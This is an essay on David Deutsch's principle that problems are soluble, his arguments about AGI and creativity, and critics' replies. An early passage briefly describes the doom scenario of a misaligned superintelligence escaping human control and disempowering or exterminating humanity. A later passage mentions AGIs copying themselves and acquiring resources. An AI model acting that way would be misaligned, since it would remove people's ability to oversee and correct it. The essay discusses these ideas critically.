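# David Deutsch's principle that problems are soluble, and its use against AI pessimism

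## What Deutsch means by optimism, and his argument for it

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book for general readers, the physicist David Deutsch states the principle of optimism: "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". On this view, wars, epidemics and famines happen because people do not know how to prevent them, and nothing in nature stops people from finding out. Deutsch founded the quantum theory of computation and follows Karl Popper in philosophy. Some of his readers have since used the principle to argue that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced, and writers who hold those fears have replied.

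The case for AI doom starts from superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might arrive quickly once AI systems can improve their own designs. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not care about people. Alignment, the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is difficult, and a small error might be enough to cause disaster. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals escapes control, humans could permanently lose their say over the future, or die out. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview for his podcast, Harris (2016) put a version of this worry to Deutsch, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the world into paper clips.

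### Explanations and where they come from

Deutsch's argument begins with the question of how people come to know anything. He is interested in explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of what is there, how it works and why. A rule that only predicts falls short of this. Before the year 2000, Deutsch had looked at calendars thousands of times, and the year had always begun with 19. If he had relied on repetition, he would have expected the next year to begin with 19 too. He expected it to begin with 20, which he had never seen, because he understood how calendars work.

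According to Deutsch and Popper, people gain that kind of understanding through conjecture and criticism, not by extracting it from observations. They guess an explanation, look for its errors and keep what survives. Observation mostly matters at the criticism stage, where it helps people choose between existing guesses. For millennia, careful observers of the night sky believed that the stars were lights set in a hollow sphere. More watching would not have helped them, because they lacked the idea that a star could be an enormous, very distant ball of hot gas.

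*The Beginning of Infinity*, a Physics Today review of Deutsch's book of the same name, calls his treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature". That may be fair, but it only slightly weakens his argument for optimism. The argument depends on the world being explicable and on people being able to find the explanations (Deutsch thinks they can understand anything that can be understood), and one can accept both claims without being a Popperian.

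Explanations matter to the argument because they give people control over their surroundings. Neither monkeys nor humans can make vitamin C in their bodies, and a monkey whose surroundings supply none dies of scurvy. Humans discovered that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and now produce the vitamin on farms and in factories. Deutsch thinks that, with the right explanations, people can do anything the laws of physics allow.

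### From the laws of nature to the cause of evils

Deutsch would like to see two maxims carved in stone: problems are inevitable, and problems are soluble. People will never run out of problems, because every good explanation raises new ones. He calls a problem soluble if the right knowledge would solve it. Somebody still has to create that knowledge, and it may not come in time.

For Deutsch, optimism is "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". Many people who died of cholera must have died within sight of a hearth where they could have boiled their water. The bacteria killed them, but Deutsch's deeper explanation is that they did not know boiling the water would have saved them. He told Harris that there is no guarantee that civilization, or the species, will survive. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, by the science journalist John Horgan, he defines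 optimism as a claim about the cause of evils, and says separately that he also expects progress to continue.

The argument for the proposition goes like this:

1. If there were some physical transformation that people could never bring about, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
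2. So for any transformation, either the laws of nature forbid it or people can achieve it, given the right knowledge.
3. The laws of nature do not forbid the removal of evils.
4. So where an evil persists, it persists because people have not known enough to remove it.

Deutsch calls step 2 a "momentous dichotomy". Harris wondered whether it was a "clever tautology", and compared it with the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the definition of a perfect being. Deutsch answered with an example. Suppose that people could never leave the solar system, whatever they learned. Then some constant of nature, such as 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, would have to limit all the known laws of physics. Such a law might exist, but nobody has any reason to propose it, and believing in a barrier without an explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural.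 He granted that this is not a proof. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who claims there is a universal barrier without naming the law behind it. Deutsch applies the same argument to ageing. A sick or old body is a physical object, no known law forbids making it healthy, and medicine has long failed to do so only because doctors did not know how.

Barriers that hold in one place and time are harder for Deutsch to answer. Harris imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch conceded that perhaps no knowledge could turn what is on the island into a scalpel, and said that the laws of physics impose this restriction on people in a particular place at a particular time. The book's version of the dichotomy already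 allows for this, because it applies to a transformation "in a given time with given resources".

The concession protects step 2 but creates a problem for step 3. The patient's death is an evil, and on that afternoon the laws of physics did forbid preventing it. The principle covers the case only if we consider an earlier time, when somebody could have known to pack a surgical kit. Deutsch's wording allows for this. He writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time", and he accepts that some evils are insuperable in the short run. He makes an exception even for medicine, since no cure can restore a patient whose brain damage has destroyed the information that made up his personality. He also says that optimism *assumes* that the prohibitions in physics are not necessarily evils. Step 3 is therefore a premise about the long run, and for anything irreversible it holds only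 before the damage occurs.

### How much counts as knowledge

Deutsch tends to treat a shortage of resources as the result of earlier ignorance, so the phrase "given the right knowledge" covers resources too. On this view, the surgeons lacked tools because of a lack of knowledge, though most people would consider these different problems. Resources count as knowledge in this sense if one can look far enough back or wait long enough. Deutsch defines wealth as the repertoire of physical transformations that one can cause, and he argues that knowledge can build up that repertoire from almost nothing. His extreme case is a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system, which is emptier than anything on Earth but holds over a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. People who knew how could fuse the hydrogen for power, make heavier elements from it and build a space station with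 laboratories. When Harris pressed him, Deutsch added that abstract knowledge would not be enough, and that someone would have to send a first machine with the knowledge built into it.

Wicked intentions are harder to explain as a lack of knowledge. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* asks whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were really a matter of insufficient knowledge. Deutsch can answer yes in two ways. The first is that morality is itself a kind of knowledge, which people improve by finding errors in it, so a tyrant is badly mistaken about what to want. The second is that everybody else failed to learn in time how to keep the tyrant from power or remove him. The first answer commits Deutsch to objective moral truth, which he accepts, writing that the principle would be false if there were no objective progress in morality. The second requires no view about morality, but it fits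 every crime ever committed, which again raises the suspicion that the principle is a tautology.

If resources, institutions and good intentions all count as knowledge, it is hard to think of a disaster that would count against the principle, because Deutsch can attribute any failure to something that somebody did not know. The principle therefore explains almost nothing about a particular failure until one adds *which* knowledge was missing. Its main claim is that the right knowledge could remove any barrier, and that could be wrong. Deutsch himself says that "problems are soluble" would be false if progress ever depended on violating a law of physics, and that the principle would be empty if there were fundamental limits to the creation of knowledge. These conditions don't help anyone judge whether a given problem will be solved.

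### The prisoner and the king's horse

Deutsch illustrates this optimistic attitude with an old story. A man sentenced to death by a tyrannical king wins a year's delay by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk within that time. That night, another prisoner asks him why he made such a bargain. He replies that a year is a long time, and that before it is over the king, the horse or he himself may be dead. "Or the horse might talk!"

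Three of those four outcomes are luck, but Deutsch adds others that the prisoner could bring about himself. He might persuade the king to repeal the law he broke, learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, find a way to escape, or think of some achievable task that would please the king more. Each may be unlikely, but he needs only one. If a new idea is going to save him, he cannot know today what it is, so he should not plan as though it will never exist.

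This is good advice for the prisoner, who was going to die anyway and gained a year from the bargain. It would be much worse advice for a free man deciding whether to risk his life on the horse. Deutsch doesn't say how the story ends, but his point doesn't depend on it, because the prisoner is an optimist whether or not he is hanged.

Deutsch notes that when mathematicians call a problem hard, they do not mean that it will probably stay unsolved, and that the difficulty itself sometimes attracts the people who solve it. John F. Kennedy said that America would go to the moon because it was hard, and the project relied on alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch thinks that people could rationally expect it to succeed without being able to put a probability on it. That is fair, but a few successes chosen in hindsight can't show how often such expectations are disappointed.

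### Against blind pessimism

Deutsch insists that this optimism does not justify recklessness. He uses "blind optimism" for proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen. His example, which he says is perhaps unfair, is the belief of the *Titanic*'s builders that the ship was practically unsinkable. "Blind pessimism" is the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He equates it with the precautionary principle and directs most of his criticism at it.

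Deutsch's main objection to blind pessimists is that they are too optimistic about existing practice. They assume it hides no disasters, but ships that break no records sink too. Protection also takes knowledge. Asteroids a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 250,000 years, and for nearly all of human history nobody could have done anything about one. Deutsch says the twenty-first century is the first in which people know how to defend themselves against them. He adds that most past civilizations have been destroyed. In his view, hardly any of them could have saved themselves by being more careful about innovation, but a little more knowledge of farming, hygiene, weapons or government would have saved nearly all of them.

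The same reasoning applies to deliberate attack. A society in which people can criticise policies and remove bad rulers without violence will find its mistakes sooner than a tyranny will. Deutsch argues that such a society stays safe by using this advantage to create knowledge faster than its enemies, and that it loses the advantage if it slows down.

Deutsch also argues that the precautionary principle rules out its own adoption. Modern civilization has never followed the principle, so switching to it would be a huge untested change of the kind it forbids. Deutsch denies that this is logic-chopping. The argument does work against a ban on everything not known to be safe, but he admits that no one seriously advocates that as a universal policy. Defenders of precaution usually want something milder, such as extra care with a particular technology when the possible harm is very large, and one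 can delay a single technology without halting progress in general.

Deutsch's own text partly supports the milder view. He writes that the harm from an innovation is always finite while the good can be unlimited, but he restricts this to an innovation "that does not destroy the growth of knowledge". Extinction would destroy it, so the comparison leaves out the case that advocates of precaution care about most. He also conceded to Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with much confidence that being ahead on average is enough.

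### The disagreement with Martin Rees

In this part of the book, Deutsch argues against Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilization a 50 per cent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He was worried about terrorists with engineered germs, laboratory accidents and, further off, intelligent robots and nanotechnology. He compared the situation to Russian roulette. No single catastrophe has to be likely, because people run the risks again with each advance and one catastrophe would be enough to end civilization.

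Deutsch replies that nothing a player thinks or does can change the odds in Russian roulette, whereas the future of civilization depends on what people think and do. It will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Deutsch calls any attempt to do so "prophecy", as opposed to prediction from a good explanation, and he thinks that prophecy tends towards pessimism. His example is Thomas Malthus, who forecast in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus was about right on population, but he missed the even faster growth in food production because it depended on discoveries still to come.

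The reply is strong against the figure of 50 per cent but weaker against the worry behind it. Undiscovered knowledge includes undiscovered weapons, and Deutsch himself remarks that people in 1900 had not even conceived of nuclear power, let alone judged it unlikely. The prisoner's reasoning also has the same form as Rees's, since both rely on there being many possibilities, each perhaps improbable, of which only one has to come true. Deutsch also allows that Rees was not trying to prophesy but warning that we are doomed unless we solve certain problems in time. Deutsch says this has always been true and always will be.

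In a public debate on 15 October 2015, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch held that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge, while Rees called for optimism about technology and pessimism about politics (Deutsch and Rees, 2015). Rees explained his pessimism about politics four years later in an interview, Planetary Ecology's *On the future* (2019). He said that we already have enough scientific knowledge to give everyone on the planet a good life, and that the failure to do it is "a political and ethical indictment". If he is right, at least one great evil persists because people do not act on knowledge they already have.

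Deutsch replies that Rees is counting only scientific knowledge. He argues that political institutions, ways of life and moral ideas are also forms of knowledge, and that all of them must improve if civilization is to last. Getting quarrelling governments to ensure that everyone eats, for example, requires more than knowing how to grow enough food, and nobody has yet worked out how to do it. This reply is reasonable, and it makes part of the disagreement verbal, since Deutsch calls political ignorance what Rees calls a failure of politics. But Rees could accept Deutsch's terms and remain just as pessimistic, because he doubts that governments will act together soon enough, and the principle of optimism gives him no reason to think they will.

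## "Creative Blocks": why Deutsch thinks today's AI is not general intelligence

If the right knowledge can solve any problem, it matters who or what can create that knowledge. In October 2012 Deutsch asked in the online magazine Aeon why no machine could yet do so. His essay, "Creative Blocks", is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every mental ability that people have, above all creativity, his term for the ability to create new explanations. He was sure that such a program was possible but that nobody was getting any closer to writing one. The Oxford Martin School (2012) hosts an abridged version that contains most of the argument.

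### Why AGI must be possible

Deutsch starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any physical process in as much detail as one likes. He credits the idea to Charles Babbage and Alan Turing and says he proved it in the 1980s using quantum theory. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had complained that people always liken the mind to the latest machine, as they once did with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that the computer is not a metaphor, because universality follows from the known laws of physics.

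A commenter on *Why no AGI?*, a blog reply to the essay, objects that a simulation is not the real thing, since a computer simulating the water cycle doesn't get wet. But a simulated mathematician who finds a proof has found a proof. The blogger worries instead that no description in terms of atoms picks out all possible vehicles, or all possible games, because a thing's purpose is what makes it a vehicle. This might make it hopeless to look for AGI by listing physical facts about brains, but simulating one working brain doesn't require a definition that covers every possible mind.

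The argument establishes that AGI is possible if brains obey the known laws of physics. It leaves open how hard the program is to find and which methods might work.

### "No progress whatever"

Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought chess programs, search engines and chatbots were a different sort of thing from an AGI. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) reproduces a line from the full essay in which he compares building an AGI without understanding how it works to building ever taller skyscrapers in the expectation that they will learn to fly.

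This verdict depends on his diagnosis, so it can't also be evidence for that diagnosis. If general intelligence differs in kind from everything programs did in 2012, better chatbots were no more progress toward it than taller skyscrapers are toward flight, but if it is built from many lesser abilities, they may have been a lot of progress. Birds also evolved flight without anyone understanding aerodynamics, which further weakens the skyscraper comparison.

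Deutsch thinks AGI is different in kind mainly because nobody can specify it the way programs are usually specified. A programmer who wants to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit can say in advance what the right output is for every input. If she wants a new explanation of dark matter, she can't list the acceptable outputs, because she would then already have the explanations and they wouldn't be new. She needs a program that can create explanations, and nobody knows how that ability works. Deutsch concludes that the obstacle is philosophical and that neither computer science nor the study of the brain will remove it.

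An obvious reply is that people can often recognise a good answer without having one, so a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and test them against astronomers' data. But there are far too many hypotheses to try at random, and many bad explanations would fit the data too. How serious these problems are depends on the subject, and on how easily and reliably a program can check answers in it.

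### Induction, probability and reward

Deutsch thinks AI researchers had picked up a false theory of knowledge, induction, which holds that minds extract theories from repeated experience. He tries to discredit it with his example of the calendar years beginning with 19. The more sophisticated version is Bayesian updating, which gives each hypothesis a probability and raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch objects that updating "cannot generate novel guesses" and can only adjust or choose among guesses that somebody has already made.

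He has also argued that probability measures the wrong thing. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain most of what physicists understand about the world. If a theory has probability *q*, its negation has probability 1 − *q*, but the negation of an explanation usually explains nothing. Bayesians can answer the first point by giving a high probability to each theory being approximately right within its own domain. The second point stands, because a vague theory is more probable than a precise one, and physicists shouldn't prefer it for that reason.

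Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people admire Bayesian reasoning, thought Deutsch was attacking a weak version of it. In the forum's thread on "Creative Blocks", one commenter agreed that an AGI must find explanations among infinitely many possible ones, and that fitting numbers to a model supplied by a programmer isn't enough. But the commenter said people on the forum already believed this, under the name of Solomonoff induction. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight, and evidence eliminates the programs whose output is wrong. Nobody has to invent the right hypothesis, because it is on the list from the start. The calendar wouldn't cause much trouble either, because a program that simply counts is shorter than one that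 counts but freezes the first two digits, and so starts with more weight.

This is a good answer in principle, but no computer can carry out the full procedure. Any workable approximation has to pick a few programs to try, and picking them would require creativity. *Why no AGI?* points out that Popper's followers have the same problem, because they also need some way of deciding which hypotheses to take up. "Conjecture" is a name for the missing ability, but Deutsch admits that nobody can say how it works, so it is hard for him to rule out that a trained network could acquire it.

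Deutsch is harsher about reward, comparing turning rewards and punishments into ideas with trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. He found it ironic that computer scientists were still building on behaviourism, the attempt to explain minds by stimulus and response, after psychologists had largely given it up. His deeper complaint, about values, is that whatever earns reward comes to dominate a reward-trained system's behaviour, whereas a person can decide that the thing earning the reward isn't worth having.

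### One idea or a lot of engineering

Deutsch ends the essay hopefully. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information responsible for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that "just a single idea" may be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence that AI is missing only something small. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small, but someone starting from nothing still has to build all four. The LessWrong thread adds that culture, or conditions in the womb, might supply part of what the genes leave out. A small genetic change might also just produce more of something that apes already have, which would support trying to reach general intelligence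 by scaling up existing AI.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible but thought that the missing work was mostly integration and engineering. He argued that engineers have to get their components to cooperate as the brain's many structures do, which evolution has adapted to work closely together. He also blamed weak hardware and a lack of money. He looks right about hardware and money but less so about integration, because the largest gains since then have come from training one broad type of network with far more data and computing power. Those gains required neither the integration Goertzel called for nor what Deutsch thought was missing, though Deutsch would deny that they were gains towards AGI.

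### Giving up the testable objective

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that to build an AGI, programmers will have to drop the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Nearly all modern machine learning uses this technique.

Deutsch's example is chess. The tree of possible continuations from any position is finite but far too big to search in full, and an engine has to find a branch that leads to checkmate or at least a draw. Deutsch says that every improvement since Turing's 1948 design has come from focusing the search more narrowly on the promising branches. An AGI could learn to win at chess, and it could also refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess engine can't consider any of this, and Deutsch thinks it plays well because its designers excluded such ideas. An AGI's objectives would themselves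 be ideas, open to revision like any others, so nobody could write them down beforehand as a test.

When he wrote this, there was good evidence that training produced narrow systems. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) describes a system for the video game Breakout that failed when somebody moved the paddle 3 per cent higher. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft at a superhuman level, needed separate training for each character and map. These systems lacked what Deutsch calls reach, an explanation's ability to work beyond the cases it was made for.

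Language models are a harder case for Deutsch. Their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, a very narrow and testable objective, yet the result is a single program that can discuss chess, decline to play it and propose a new game. People dispute whether it understands any of that, but the claim that effort on AI always narrows the range of a program's "thoughts" no longer fits the facts.

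Evolution also poses a problem for the argument. Natural selection has one criterion, the copying of genes, and it produced people who can choose not to have children. Deutsch discusses evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual environment, and he objects mainly on the moral ground that the experiment would cause vast suffering. He doesn't say that it could not work. If it could, selection by a fixed criterion can produce creativity, and the ban on testable objectives is more advice about how one ought to make an AGI than a proof about what is possible.

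### Altman's question

On 24 September 2025 Deutsch repeated that real intelligence means creating knowledge, and that brute-force training alone won't produce it. He had joined Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, live from Oxford while Altman was on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Altman had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, and his host surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, according to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*.

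Altman then asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. He asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

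This was a real concession, because Altman had stipulated that the output would still look like a language model's. Deutsch was therefore not ruling out a system for what it is made of or how its answers look. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without mastering many other topics. That objection matters if AGI is defined by breadth of skill, but Deutsch defines it by the ability to create explanations.

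Deutsch cared more about the story behind a discovery than about the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. He argues that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", which is different from turning prompts into output. So a GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity because a physicist had typed in the question might not qualify as a general intelligence. An obvious difficulty is that a model trained on thousands of scientific memoirs can produce a fluent story about why it chose a problem, whether or not the story is true.

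Deutsch has continued to make this argument. A programme of talks listed by the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* has him leading a discussion of large language models (LLMs) on 30 July 2026, titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

### If a program proves something new

Programs trained towards a testable objective can already make discoveries. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins gives the Nobel-winning work on protein folding as a prime example. Deutsch could discount that example, because a program can predict a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way. A mathematical proof would be harder to dismiss. A few days before Collins's essay appeared in 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem,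 a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Many mathematicians criticised the claim, but the question it raises for Deutsch doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

Deutsch's essay suggests that if a program trained in this way proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians, the proof could be explanatory knowledge in his sense. He lists understanding why there are infinitely many prime numbers among the things that only brains can do, and what people understand there is a proof. Some proofs only work through cases and don't help the reader understand why the theorem is true. But if mathematicians could build on the ideas in the program's proof, it would be hard to call the proof a mere calculation. The programmers also could not have supplied a proof that nobody had yet found.

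The case also exposes a gap in the dark matter argument. In mathematics one can specify success completely without knowing the solution, because a checker can verify a new proof. Training towards a testable objective could therefore yield new knowledge, at least where such a checker exists. Collins draws roughly the same line. He allows that computers can make discoveries in a "closed space", with clean data or fixed rules, including discoveries beyond human reach, but he is sceptical outside it. In the 1980s people said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it had only found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. It had not collected the data or separated them from noise. He argues that frontier science needs a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw.

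That distinction is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for Deutsch. Human mathematicians spend much of their time on problems that other people posed, under rules that other people fixed, and he would hardly say that this work isn't creative. He can reply that they chose to work on the problem, but then the program's deficiency is that it lacks a motive of its own, which is much narrower than being unable to create explanations.

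### Could anything count against him?

Deutsch's answer to Altman shows that he can imagine being convinced, but it is much less clear what would convince him short of an AI solving quantum gravity. He holds that there is no test for thinking, and expects that we will know an AGI when we see one. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a program created some knowledge or its programmer put it there, and that we need an explanation of how the program works.

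But Deutsch says nobody knows how creativity works. If so, nobody can inspect a trained network and tell whether it is creative. His confidence that today's systems lack creativity must come from his view that this type of training can't produce it, which is the claim in dispute. He also doesn't hold humans to the same standard, since people recognised one another as thinkers long before anyone had a theory of the brain.

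Deutsch could make his criterion easier to refute by saying in advance what a system would have to do to meet it. The system might have to pick an unsolved problem that nobody had assigned, propose an explanation that experts found new and good, and abandon earlier attempts for reasons supported by its records. Such a list would not define thinking, and Deutsch might dislike it because it resembles an exam. But without something like it, he can always describe an AI's next discovery as the result of a search towards a goal that somebody else supplied.

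## AGIs as people, equal to humans in what they can understand

If somebody writes an AGI, Deutsch expects it to be a person. He uses "universal explainer" for a being that can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood, and he counts every universal explainer as a person, whether human, alien or program. He thinks humans are already universal explainers. An AGI therefore could not stand above humans as humans stand above ants, because humans could in principle understand anything it understood.

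Late in *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch responds to people who expect machines to produce superhuman minds and end the human era. He writes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He accepts that machines could run the existing kind of thinking faster, give it more working memory and take over the routine parts, as computers already do. But he argues that no artificial scientist or philosopher will ever use a concept that humans are inherently unable to grasp. Readers later debated this paragraph in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022). In his 2019 essay, Deutsch adds that differences in speed and memory "can be equalized by technology", since people could use an AGI's hardware to speed up their own thinking.

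### Two kinds of universality

The argument involves two kinds of universality, only one of which is widely accepted. Deutsch bases his argument that AGI is possible on computational universality, which concerns hardware and implies that brains and computers differ only in speed and capacity. Explanatory universality means that people can grasp every explanation. In *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch said that explanatory universality "rests on Turing universality and that rests on physics".

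Deutsch's own remarks about apes suggest that computational universality isn't enough to establish that humans can understand whatever an AGI can. He guesses that rewiring an ape's brain neuron by neuron could give it a fully human intellect. If so, apes already have more or less the right hardware and fail to understand quantum theory because they run the wrong program. The fact that human hardware is universal therefore doesn't prove that the human program is the best possible one. Deutsch also says that the rewiring would create a person inside deficient hardware, which is different from teaching an ape physics. By the same reasoning, running a superior mind's program on an enhanced human brain might just create a superior mind in a human head.

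Commenters in a LessWrong thread, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, made a similar objection. One said that a person with an endless notebook and endless time could compute an enormous value of the fast-growing Ackermann function and still not understand the result. Another imagined explaining to a kindergarten child what group theory implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea why he was doing it. A defender posting as alanf answered that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding, since he allows that there might be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer. The critic conceded the point but said it left no strong reason to think that humans can explain everything, and added that humans would hardly be able to name something they couldn't think of.

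Deutsch makes a separate argument against Martin Rees, who has speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if people only lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He answers the idea that they lack something deeper with his usual objection to unexplained barriers, which is that believing in one amounts to believing in the supernatural.

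This is a good reason not to assert any particular limit. But the chimpanzee's limit isn't supernatural, and Rees only suggests that humans might have one too. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so they aren't a precedent for a creature that explains some things and can't explain others. That makes his view a reasonable conjecture. In the book, he calls it a "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are no levels in between.

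### Equal minds and unequal power

Häggström argued in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that even if Deutsch is right, people still have many cognitive and other shortcomings today, so the theory doesn't rule out robots that could exterminate them. Such a military advantage would surely be an "important sense" in which humans and AIs were unequal, and Deutsch had written that there would be none. In the blog comments, Häggström added that the same reasoning would imply he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers.

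Häggström's anonymous critic replied that Deutsch never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity. The critic is right, since Deutsch says in the 2019 essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But Häggström's objection does count against the words "in every important sense", and against anyone who finds the equality reassuring, because people often lose wars to their intellectual equals.

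*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all general-purpose computers are equally capable because they can run the same programs. Deutsch answers that people could use technology to upgrade themselves, but the timing matters. An AGI would run on fast hardware from its first day, and nobody can yet make a brain think a thousand times faster by attaching a processor to it. His answer therefore has the same weakness as the principle of optimism, which is that the necessary knowledge might come too late.

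One of Häggström's commenters quotes Elliot Temple, who read drafts of Deutsch's book, as saying that an AGI with a thousand times a brain's computing power would be roughly as good as a thousand people. Temple meant this to play down superintelligence, but a thousand capable people who never disagree about what to do would be a formidable organisation. Deutsch says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm. He adds that this has nothing to do with AGIs, since it has always been true of humans. But it would still be a problem if AGIs greatly increased the number of such people.

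### Illiterate adults and clever cats

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the hypothesis already fails for humans and animals. He argues in his January 2022 essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* that it can't explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Patel also raised both points with Deutsch on his podcast, in the episode *David Deutsch*.

Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that brain damage does prevent some people from doing such things, but that a difficulty affecting 24 per cent of the population must be in the software. He compared them to Brett Hall, a populariser of his work, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want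 to enough to learn it. Deutsch said that people who can't read a driving licence live, in effect, in a different culture, and would have to learn a lot more of his culture before they could understand quantum computers.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised by different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as for one person tested on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere. He suggested that twins might share some trait that makes adoptive parents treat them alike without noticing, and that this treatment, say between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, might determine IQ. Patel found it odd that researchers had missed a trait that parents in different families reliably respond to.

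Patel's argument is the stronger one here. Deutsch doesn't name the trait, and supposing an unknown trait could explain away any evidence of heredity. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in a conversation with Deutsch hosted by Joseph Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker said that genetic differences account for a surprising share of the variation in nearly every measurable psychological trait. He also said that even identical twins raised together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, so genes and a shared home don't explain everything. Deutsch attributes much of the rest to creativity.

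Deutsch doesn't need to win this argument. A universal explainer can be slow, so people could differ from birth in speed and memory and still all be able, in principle, to understand the same things. But if modest differences in speed and memory between human brains help determine who can learn quantum computing in one lifetime, the much larger differences between a brain and an AGI could matter far more.

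Patel's example of a clever animal is a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, having never seen another cat do it. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test, but Deutsch thinks the cat is running a very sophisticated genetic program. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest also meets a pattern of trees no wolf has seen before, but another wolf in its place would do the same thing. Deutsch says that no animal can tell a story, and that doing so is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

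Deutsch gave the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) better evidence. Richard Byrne, who studies animal behaviour, watched gorillas that had learned a series of movements to get at a difficult food. A gorilla with a disabled thumb keeps making a movement that no longer does anything, apparently because it never knew what the movement was for. Squirrels on a concrete floor go through the motions of burying nuts. Elaborate behaviour can evidently occur without understanding. But Deutsch can attribute any clever act by an animal to its genes, much as he can attribute any likeness between twins to an unknown trait.

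### Rights, copies and votes

Deutsch thinks that AGIs would be people, whatever the law said. Since an AGI by definition has every mental ability that people have, he considers it racist to deny that it is a person because it runs on silicon. In the version of "Creative Blocks" on the Oxford Martin School's site, he describes legal puzzles this would create. The person would be the running program, so taking away its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. But anyone could copy the program at the touch of a button. It is unclear whether two copies still executing identical steps would be one person or two, whether they should have one vote or two, and whether deleting one would be murder or a minor assault.

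Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, asked Deutsch what would happen if someone copied a mind a billion times. Deutsch was not very worried. He said that two copies on one computer would each get half the memory and half the processing time, and that an AGI that wanted a second computer would have to earn the money for one. He thought "one person, one vote" would need modifying, but noted that countries already respect the human rights of children and foreigners who can't vote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that nobody could punish an AGI, because it could survive as a backup. Deutsch replied that courts could fine it, which would reduce the resources it runs on.

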